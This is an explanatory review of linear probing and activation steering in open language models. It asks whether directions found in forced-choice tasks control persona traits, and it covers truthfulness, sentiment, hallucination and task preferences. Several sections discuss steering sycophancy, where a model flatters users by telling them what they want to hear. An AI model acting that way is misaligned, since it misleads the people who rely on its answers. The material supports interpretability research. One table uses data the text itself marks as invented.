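# Do steering directions found in narrow tasks also control persona traits in chat models?

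## Probes, steering and what would count as transfer

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many properties of a text, or of the answer the model is about to give, correspond to directions in the space of these activations. Researchers have found directions for the truth of a statement, for flattery, for refusing a request, and for which of two options the model will pick. Steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs. This often changes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't change the weights, which are the numbers set during training.

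Much of this work starts from narrow tasks, which are controlled tests with few possible answers, such as a forced choice, a questionnaire item or a true-false judgment. People mostly use chat models for free conversation, where persona traits matter more. A persona trait is a disposition that shows across many conversations, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), extraversion or a formal style. Whether a direction that shifts test answers also shifts such a trait is an open empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, whose activations anyone can read and edit, so it may not apply to larger commercial systems.

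### The residual stream

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. For every token it keeps one vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 entries.

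The additive design makes steering possible. If an experimenter adds a vector at layer 13, it stays in the sum that layers 14 to 32 receive as input, unless one of them cancels it. A direction is also a vector with 4,096 entries, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

### What a linear probe proves

A linear probe is a weight vector w that predicts a label from activations. To fit one for truthfulness, a researcher collects statements with labels (1 for true, 0 for false), runs the model on each, and records the activation h at the last token. An optimiser then chooses w and an offset b so that

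p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

matches the labels as closely as possible. The researcher checks the result on statements that played no part in the fitting. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They fitted a separate probe to the output of each attention head, a component inside a layer that moves information between tokens. Many heads gave results no better than chance. The best one classified 83.3% of the held-back pairs correctly, against 50% for guessing.

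High probe accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to the procedure. Researchers train the model on one task and the probe on another, then measure the probe's accuracy without reference to the model's own predictions.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover information that is useless for the task a model was trained on. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83% accuracy, about as well as from encoders trained on mixed tenses. In related runs that started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, accuracy fell to between 60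 and 63%, which suggests that most of the tense information came from the pretrained vectors. The encoders were small and predate chat models, but the argument does not depend on size, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the warning for current interpretability work. A sycophancy probe could likewise be accurate because it detects exclamation marks.

### Mean differences and the steering formula

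There is a simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations over examples that have the property, average them over examples that lack it, and subtract. With N matched pairs this comes to

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs of prompts from two-option questions. They ended each question once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter, and recorded the activation at that letter. Subtracting one set of activations from the other removes whatever the two versions share and leaves whatever differs on average, including differences the researchers did not intend.

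Steering then replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

and lets the rest of the model run on h′. The steering coefficient α sets how far the push goes, and its sign sets which way. Panickssery and colleagues applied the push at every token after the user's prompt. Asked about a plan to eat nothing but dessert, Llama 2 called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at α = 2, and recommended a balanced diet at α = −2.

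A steering coefficient α means little outside its own experiment, because the lengths of the steering vector v and the activation h vary between layers and models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of αv as a fraction of the typical length of h. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) multiplies the steering term by the length of h. It also finds that the direction that detects a property best is generally not the one that steers it best.

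The methods took their present form within about half a year. Earlier in 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues had steered GPT-2-XL, a small older model, with the difference between a single pair of prompts. In June Li and colleagues pushed the outputs of a few dozen selected attention heads toward truthful answers. In October *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to honesty, emotion and power-seeking, among other things, usually using the main axis of variation among the differences between paired activations as the direction. Contrastive activation addition followed in December, using many pairs and one layer of the residual stream, as described above. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) later wrote the last three methods in one notation and proved that the mean difference is the constant shift v that minimises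 the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it guarantees nothing about behaviour. In the paper's tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the mean difference also moved multiple-choice answers furthest for all seven behaviours.

### The random-direction control

Zou and colleagues sort the evidence about a direction into correlation, manipulation (what changes when you push along it), termination (what fails when you remove it) and recovery (what returns when you put it back). Probing supplies only correlation. Steering is a form of manipulation, but it needs a control because almost any push changes the output if it is hard enough.

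The usual control repeats the intervention with a random vector of equal length. Li and colleagues scored LLaMA-7B by multiplying the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" is never wrong. The score was 30.5% without steering and 31.2% with the best of several strengths along a random direction. Steering along the mean difference gave 42.3%, a gain too large to be explained by disturbance alone.

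Equal length does not mean equal disturbance, however. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, point out that the later layers may be far more sensitive along some directions than along others. They match directions by KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities shift, here on unrelated text. If F is the matrix that describes this sensitivity and s is the behaviour score, then for small pushes with divergence κ

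Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Once κ is fixed, directions can differ only in how well they line up with the behaviour, which is what we want to measure. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an anti-sycophancy vector moved the forced-choice score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions reached that, but 5% of them had effects above 2.35, more than half as large, so one or two random vectors are a weak control. Raj reports that random directions had almost no effect on average across 109 steering settings. That is broadly consistent with this spread, because random directions raise the score about as often as they lower it and their effects mostly cancel in the average.

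A direction can also beat random vectors without representing what it is named after. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction of interest, so beating one is a weak test. A supposed flattery vector that actually produced short, cheerful answers would easily pass it.

### Three questions that run together

It helps to distinguish three results that a paper may report under one heading. The first is whether the direction detects the trait, which held-out accuracy measures. The second is whether adding the direction changes the model's answers in the narrow task more than adding random directions does. The third is whether adding it changes the persona, meaning how the model converses on prompts unrelated to the test.

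Reading a trait from a model's activations, steering its answers and changing its persona are separate results, and showing one does not establish the others. A model's activations may encode that a user wants praise without that information affecting the reply. Steering may make the model more likely to answer "B" without changing any of its dispositions. Zou and colleagues cautioned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it, and inferring a change in persona from a controlled answer is an even larger step.

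### Transfer by degrees

A direction transfers if it has its intended effect in a setting other than the one where researchers found and tuned it. The new setting can be more or less similar to the original. In a fair test, researchers fix the direction, layer and coefficient before they start.

The nearest form of transfer is to new items of the same test. The effect transfers if it keeps its sign and roughly its size on questions that nobody used to compute or tune the vector. If it is no larger than the effect of random directions, the vector only fit the old questions. Raj froze those 109 settings, across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the items used for tuning and 0.124 on new ones. Panickssery and colleagues were less strict, since they chose the best layer by its effect on the held-out questions.

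Transfer can be tested by changing the answer letters or their order while keeping the content of the questions the same. A direction transfers only if its effect follows the meaning of the answer rather than the old letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) computed directions from questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then froze the directions and reassigned the letters. With the original lettering, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63. Under five new letterings, the old target letter still gained between 3.00 and 4.13 over the old opposite letter, while the change for the target meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A component with 15.4% of the direction's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect.

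The result did not hold in every test. On a second set of moral judgments, the effect followed the answer's meaning rather than its letter. On a test of logical inference, it followed the meaning in one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, and the letter in the other three. But a multiple-choice gain measured with only one assignment of letters to answers could reflect either the meaning or the letter, and many published gains were measured this way.

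In open-ended generation, the model writes free text instead of choosing from listed answers, and a second model usually scores it. Trait scores would be evidence of transfer if they rose under a positive coefficient and fell under a negative one, by more than under random directions, while the text stayed coherent. Scores that don't change count against transfer, and so do scores that rise only as the text becomes incoherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers still evaluate steering mainly by multiple choice and that steering's effects on free text remain understudied.

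A more distant form of transfer applies a vector from question-answering to a new kind of task, such as writing summaries, stories or code. Li and colleagues took an early step in this direction when they applied their truthfulness directions, unchanged, to other factual benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6 to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Both tests still had the model rank ready-made answers, so the subject matter changed more than the task did. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that transfer across tasks depends on how natural the steering is in the target task. A null result is therefore ambiguous, because the task may leave little room for the trait, as filling in a tax form does for extraversion. Plainly instructing the model to show the trait provides a useful comparison. If the instruction works in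 the new task and the vector does not, transfer has failed.

The furthest setting is long or agentic use, where the model converses over many turns or uses tools over many steps. A direction transfers to this setting if the trait is still present late in the session and the model can still complete its task. Raj's single-reply experiments offer a hint that steering could interfere with completing the task. Out of 288 matched sets of three replies, 12 included a reply that had not ended after 4,096 tokens, all from Llama 3.1 8B. Steering acts on every token, so this problem is presumably more likely in longer runs.

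The ordering is by distance, and a vector can miss a nearer test but still pass a farther one. Gao and colleagues found that a published sycophancy vector did not raise the multiple-choice score but did raise sycophancy in free answers.

### How researchers score an effect

A forced-choice test can be scored by the share of items on which the model picks the target option or, more finely, by the probability of that option relative to the alternative, e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻)), where z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to the two. This probability can change without changing the model's choice. If it rises from 0.30 to 0.45, for example, the model still picks the alternative. Luo and colleagues ran into this problem on independent data, where the difference in logits shifted as intended in one of their models but accuracy did not shift as intended in any of them.

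The standard way to score free text is to give a judge model a rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour. How far to trust such ratings depends on whether anyone compared them with human ones. Gao and colleagues did so for 180 replies and found that their panel of three judge models agreed closely with people (a correlation of 0.93). Luo and colleagues ran a similar check, which their automatic judge failed. Raj did not validate the judge against human ratings.

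Trait scores also need an accompanying coherence score, which rates whether the text still makes sense. *Where to Steer* (2026), for instance, has GPT-5.5 rate fluency, repetition and coherence from 1 to 5. Strong steering often produces degenerate text, and as *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes, a judge may then count nonsense as hallucination and report a success.

### The retention ratio, with an invented example

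When both settings use the same kind of score, a single number can express how much of an effect survives:

retention = effect in the new setting / effect in the old setting,

where each effect is the steered score minus the unsteered one, preferably with the average effect of random directions taken off as well. Raj computed it for sycophancy vectors that crossed between questions about natural-language processing and questions about politics. The median was 46.5%, over only the nine cases in which the original effect was clearly above zero. That restriction matters, because dividing by an effect of one or two points can yield almost any ratio.

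Chance performance should also be subtracted before calculating how much of its performance a probe retains. Sadeghi and Becker transfer probes from one model to another and score them on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. Without the correction, a useless probe would seem to retain more than half the performance of one that scores 0.9. They set thresholds for the retained share in advance, at 0.8 for strong sharing and below 0.5 for weak, and acknowledge that these are just round numbers. A change of 30 percentage points and a change of 1.2 on a judge's ten-point scale can't be compared as a ratio, so the most one can compare is the sign of each effect and how certain it is.

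Suppose a team finds a direction for caution by having a model choose between safe and risky plans. A probe along this direction predicts the model's choice on new items with 90% accuracy. The team then holds everything fixed and measures how often the model chooses the safe plan. The numbers in the text and table are invented.

| Setting (invented data) | Unsteered | Random direction | Steered | Net effect | Retention |
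|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forced choice | 50% | 52% | 80% | 28 points | – |
| New items | 51% | 52% | 78% | 26 points | 0.93 |
| Letters reassigned | 50% | 51% | 65% | 14 points | 0.50 |
| Free advice, judged safe or risky | 46% | 47% | 57% | 10 points | 0.36 |

The net effect is the steered figure minus the random-direction figure. Changing the letters removes half of it, so about half of the original gain was specific to those letters. The free-advice row has a ratio only because the judge sorted each reply into safe or risky, the same unit as the choices. The team also has a judge rate caution from 1 to 10 in ordinary conversations about films, recipes and homework. These ratings are in a different unit, so they have no ratio. The vector hardly changes them, with an average of 4.0 without steering, 4.1 with random directions and 4.2 with the vector.

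The direction can be used to detect the choice and to change it, and its effect carries over in part to written advice about plans, but there is no sign of a more cautious persona. The retention estimate of 0.36 is also imprecise. With 200 replies in each condition, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about five points, so the true retention could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.7.

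## Truthfulness and sentiment: the direction that detects best is not the one that steers best

A researcher can steer a trait with a direction taken from a trained probe or from a mean difference. Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering without checking how well it steers. Sadeghi and Becker tested this practice in November 2026. They built a continuous family of directions between the two and measured how well each one detects a concept and how strongly it steers. In all their main experiments, different directions were best for detection and for steering. If an attempt to steer a persona trait with a probe's weights fails, the reason may only be a poor choice of direction.

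### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Δμ is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. The within-class covariance matrix, Σ_W, describes how widely activations of the same class spread in each direction. A large spread makes detection harder because variation within a class hides the difference between the classes. Fisher's linear discriminant therefore uses the direction Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to Δμ where the spread is large. When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score separates them better than the projection onto this direction.

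In a language model Σ_W has thousands of rows and columns. The experimenters had fewer examples than that, so their estimate of the matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple of the identity matrix I before inverting:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

and scale the result to length one. With a small λ, the covariance largely determines the direction. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ_W and w_λ turns into the plain mean difference. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because raw variances differ by a factor of several hundred thousand between the models they tested.

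### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the class means differ by Δμ = (1, 1). Within each class, the entries are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25. Dividing each entry of Δμ by the corresponding variance gives the discriminant direction, (0.25, 4), which lies almost entirely along the second entry.

The usual measure of detection is AUROC. Draw one example with the concept and one without: AUROC is the chance that the first gets the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5. For Gaussian classes it follows from the distance between the class means along w, measured in standard deviations:

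d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣ_W w), AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the discriminant, d′ = 4.25/√4.25 ≈ 2.06, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. For the mean difference, d′ = 2/√4.25 ≈ 0.97, and the AUROC is only 0.75.

Now use each direction for steering, with a push of length one. Suppose the later layers compute the behaviour from the first entry.

| Direction | Unit vector | AUROC | Push on first entry, relative to mean difference |
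|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (λ = 0) | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| λ = τ = 2.125 | (0.36, 0.93) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The discriminant moves the first entry about one-eleventh as much as the mean difference does. It gives that entry little weight because noise makes it less useful for classification. But a noisy entry can still control the output. If the later layers used the second entry instead, the discriminant would steer better than the mean difference by a factor of 1.4. So we can't tell from the algebra alone which direction steers best.

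There is still a general reason to favour the mean difference. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014, writing about brain imaging, that a classifier's weights are a filter, which differs from the pattern of activity it detects. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. For the discriminant, the result is proportional to Δμ. In the example, Σ_W times (0.25, 4) is exactly (1, 1), and the total covariance, which includes the gap between the classes, gives the same direction. If steering works by reproducing the change in activations that normally accompanies the concept, the pattern is the right vector to add.

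### Detection and steering at the same side effect

Like Luo and colleagues, Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal KL divergence instead of equal length. They steered along each direction at several strengths and measured the divergence on 200 neutral sentences. For each model and concept, they then read off every effect at the same small divergence, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. This matches the directions only on neutral text, so two directions that disturb it equally may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

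The experimenters steered instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, each at a layer a little below the middle. For truthfulness, they took the directions from TruthfulQA answers labelled true or false, and measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they took the directions from Yelp reviews. They gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering changed the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. They computed the directions on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

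Detection was best at λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger values of λ, between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives the steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect when both have the same side effect.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
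| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 |

The gap between detection and steering is clearest in Gemma. Its mean-difference direction for truthfulness separates true from false answers with an AUROC of only 0.596, where chance is 0.5, but it steers about as well as any direction in the family.

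Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements for both concepts at ten depths in each model to check that the result did not depend on one layer. For each of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth, they compared the range of directions statistically tied with the best detector to the range statistically tied with the best steering direction. In 59 of them, the steering range lay further toward the mean difference, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference had no steering effect.

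A crude model, which assumes that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference Δμ, accounts for most of this. In this model, the effect of steering along w_λ relative to steering along Δμ is the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by how many times harder one can push along w_λ before reaching the limit on side effects. Near the best probe, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46 and the push could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, but were too low for Gemma throughout.

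### Where steering works best

The evidence for which direction steers best is weaker. For truthfulness, no direction beat the mean difference by the 10% the experimenters had required in advance. For sentiment, an intermediate direction was chosen on one set of held-out reviews and tested on another, where it steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference.

Most of that gain came from a mismatch in the texts. Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review but applied steering to a 24-word opening with a fixed ending. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also steered much less effectively, producing 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect instead of 76 to 100%. The best detection direction still differed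 from the best steering direction in all six cases.

The steering method also matters. When the activation was rotated toward the direction, instead of having the direction added to it, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because the rotation switched on and off depending on the activation, which favoured the intermediate directions. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default, but nobody has shown that it is the best direction.

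These measurements are also very narrow. They record shifts in likelihood, which may leave the model's answer unchanged, and the prompts were plain text without the formatting that chat models normally receive. The results help in choosing a direction to try in conversation, but they don't show what it will do there.

### Probes restricted to directions with an effect

If a probe steers badly because it relies on parts of the activation that later layers mostly ignore, then keeping it away from those parts should help. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried this with 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They began by splitting the effect of a small push v into three factors:

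change in concept ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the output logits. The vector r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by each token's current probability.

Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness, σ(r), is small when the model gives the concept's words almost no probability, because steering mostly shifts probability among words that were already likely. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the push favours the right words. When alignment is low, steering toward a concept can suppress that concept.

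Capacity was concentrated in a few dozen of several thousand directions. Mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than ordinary probes, which fits the results on truthfulness.

Shafran and Geva built what they call a causal probe by averaging the sensitivity of the output over many examples, keeping the 128 directions with the largest downstream effect, and training a probe restricted to them. Median detection accuracy fell slightly, from 93.8% to 90.4%. To test steering, they had each model continue neutral openings for up to 50 tokens while a judge rated the text for the concept and for fluency. The median score improved by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. This brought the probes roughly level with the mean difference in many cases, so the restriction mostly corrects a weakness of probes that the mean difference doesn't share.

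The alignment results are less encouraging for transfer, because the direction that best promotes a concept depends on the text the model is processing. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction optimised for one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and under 10% in early layers. A fixed vector can still work on average, as the steering scores show, but its effect on a particular reply may be weak or reversed. This is a reason to test a direction found in a forced-choice task on many kinds of conversation before treating it as a persona control.

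### Hallucination: detection without control

Most of the directions compared so far steered the model to some extent. In several attempts to correct hallucinations (fluent but false answers), researchers found a direction that detects errors, but steering along it had almost no effect.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked 500 trivia questions of seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Probes on the activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. In five of the seven models, the confidence of the model's output separated them better. The researchers then added a steering vector at six strengths, three in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

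The choice between a discriminant and a mean difference can't explain this failure, because the steering vector was already a difference of class means, computed after compressing the activations. A more basic problem is that the test required the model to produce a fact. GPT-2 Small answered only 13.2% of the questions correctly, and steering can't retrieve a name that the weights don't contain. A total of exactly zero is also suspicious, because a strong disturbance usually turns a few wrong answers right by accident. The study doesn't describe a positive control, which would use the same code to steer a behaviour that others have already steered successfully.

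Sadeghi and Becker separated these issues by steering Llama, Qwen and Gemma toward "I don't know" on 4,000 questions about lesser-known facts. For errors that the model did not repeat consistently, steering raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, respectively, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect. For confident errors, which the model repeated in at least four of five further attempts, the rate rose by only 2 to 5 points. Steering rarely turned an error into a correct answer. Even on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt, it did so in only 3 to 11% of cases, about as often as the random direction.

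That makes the failure to induce refusals in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) more informative, because refusing requires no hidden fact. The paper tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) from layer 5 onward, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the mean activation difference between fake and real questions made refusals rarer. A second direction was built from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". It cut fabrication to about 40% and caused no false refusals on 50 real questions.

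The mean difference backfired here, after performing so well on truthfulness, probably because it contained little about refusing. The researchers had compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, and Gemma usually answered both kinds confidently. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, by contrast, the model had abstained on most of the questions in the "unknown" class. A mean difference seems more likely to steer a behaviour if the behaviour differs between the two sets of examples. This would favour persona vectors, which come from answers that do or do not express the trait.

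Results on medical questions are similar. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tried to reduce hallucination by changing the most predictive neurons, the main axis of variation, or the mean difference between hallucinated and correct answers. None of these reduced it on held-out questions, in a comparison that included random neurons and unrelated directions. The same gap between prediction and control appears beyond factual errors, in a risk-calibration probe that predicts an agent's choices but does not steer them and in probes for empathy, both discussed later.

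### Why the angle does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues considered a simple test for predicting whether a detector will steer, the cosine between the direction that detects a behaviour and the direction that produces it. For invented names the cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In three further models it was between 0.13 and 0.20. Some of this small positive value may come from the word lists, since both directions promote "I" and demote "The".

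Galeone and colleagues argued that the cosine between the detecting and steering directions does not show whether a behaviour can be steered. Their comparison case was whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, which is easy to steer. A single direction both detected this behaviour and removed it completely, so the cosine was 1 only because they had used the same vector for both purposes. When they built a separate detector from activations, the cosine was close to chance here too.

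A behaviour does not have one detection direction, because in thousands of dimensions many nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same two sets of examples. For invented names, two of the detectors each had an AUROC of about 1, but the cosine between them was 0.11. The angle to the refusal direction therefore depends on which detector the researcher picks. Behaviour also varies while the geometry stays the same. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused all the invented questions without steering.

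The two behaviours did differ in whether the steering direction also worked as a detector. Its AUROC was near 1 for formatting but only about 0.7 for refusal. This test requires a direction that already steers, so it can't replace the steering experiment. It also fails as a general rule, because Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness steers even though it barely works as a detector.

Sadeghi and Becker used a linear map, fitted on neutral text, to transfer the sentiment directions of Llama and Qwen to Gemma. The transferred directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they steered Gemma about 70% as strongly as it did. This doesn't contradict the success of their crude model, which uses a cosine, because that model measures angles from a direction whose steering effect is already known, and within a single family of related directions.

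Galeone and colleagues also tried to turn the detector into a steering direction by rotating it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On 30 questions about subtle fakes, such as an invented treaty, refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated direction, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. In a smaller trial on 20 easier fakes, the unrotated detector gave 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The rotated direction has a useful steering effect, but it remains unclear whether the rotation is responsible, because the first trial did not compare it with the unrotated detector.

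### Is the steering method to blame?

Roy and colleagues acknowledge two possible explanations for their null result. The direction may accompany hallucination without helping to cause it, or the intervention may be too crude, since they applied it at only one layer and one token, just before the answer began. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one estimated direction can be used in several different interventions, depending on the operation, the layers and the token positions. The failure of one intervention is therefore weak evidence that the others would fail.

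Shafran and Geva pushed toward "green" at different tokens of a short text about coloured boxes, and the estimated effect was 3.2 times larger at an earlier mention of the word than at the final token. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes preliminary tests in which a direction detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but removing it did not help because later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. The paper's explanation is that generation settles into a stable course, and a straight push does not move it off that course. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along a curve that stays among the activations a model normally produces, instead of along a straight line that may leave them.

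Xun (2026) argues in *Lagged Coupling* that if a direction is good for reading a variable, simply adding it is the most direct test of whether it is also good for writing that variable. Xun tested this in six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots from throughout training, using eight snapshots of each. A probe read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.99 after only 1,000 training steps. But pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot. Four of the other five moved the answer the wrong way, and chance alone would produce about two exceptions. As Xun says, this challenges the assumption that a direction that reads a variable can also write it, but does not show that steering is impossible. The test used only the probe's own weights, which Sadeghi and Becker's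 results give a reason to expect to steer poorly, so a mean difference might have done better.

The most direct test of this explanation is Liu's (2026) *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. The model can therefore produce the right answer, which removes the main objection to the trivia experiment. Liu then varied the factors that critics blame, across 29 configurations. These included directions computed from mean differences and from probe weights, steering at one, three or five layers, subspaces of up to five dimensions, and directions taken from the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer.

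None of them reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed it by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering changed 38 to 56% of the answers in the conditions that Liu examined in full, but it broke more answers than it fixed. The same code did steer refusal. So for this problem, at least, using more layers or another position does not make the method work.

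A small learned network that changed activations nonlinearly raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104. With p = 0.025, the gain would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the roughly thirty interventions that Liu tried. Linear steering may still be the obstacle, but this result gives little support for that idea yet. The probe's detection was also modest, at 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger class, so this is a weaker example of detection without control than the invented names.

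Liu's results also suggest that the two explanations are incomplete. Removing the mean-difference direction for these errors reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 on average. The direction therefore has some causal role, even though adding it corrects nothing. Liu found that about 88% of it coincides with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and pushing along that shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A direction can be causal and still be poor for steering if the model also uses it for other purposes. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a vector that reliably shifts behaviour is useful for steering but is not necessarily the variable through which the model itself produces that behaviour.

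The refusal direction, which did steer the model, had almost no overlap with the directions for the medical errors. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern held more widely, a trait such as a formal style might be easier to steer than one closely tied to reasoning, such as checking one's own answers.

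## A preference direction learned from task choices and applied to open conversation

Steering has more room to change a model's preferences than its factual knowledge, because a model can always choose one task over another, but steering can't supply a fact the model lacks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) learned a direction from such choices and then applied it in open conversation under several personas. This is the closest test so far of whether a direction from a narrow task also controls how a model converses. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the direction controlled choices almost completely. It also changed conversations, but how it changed them depended on the persona the model was already playing.

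### From task choices to a direction

The experiment used 6,000 prompts, each asking for one task. They ranged from ordinary user requests and competition mathematics to harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks at a time and had it choose one and complete it. They then gave each task a utility, μ, so that the formula

P(A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

fitted the observed choices as well as possible, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If A's utility is higher by 1, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. In an earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, about 15 comparisons per task gave stable results, and utilities from repeated runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

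Next, the researchers gave the model each task on its own and recorded the activation h at the token that ends the user's turn. They fitted a ridge probe, which is a linear probe that predicts a number and has a penalty on large weights, by minimising

Σ (μᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The weight vector w is the preference direction. In Gemma, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and 0.83 when the tasks came from a topic left out of the fitting. In Qwen3.5 122B, the other main model in the study, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87.

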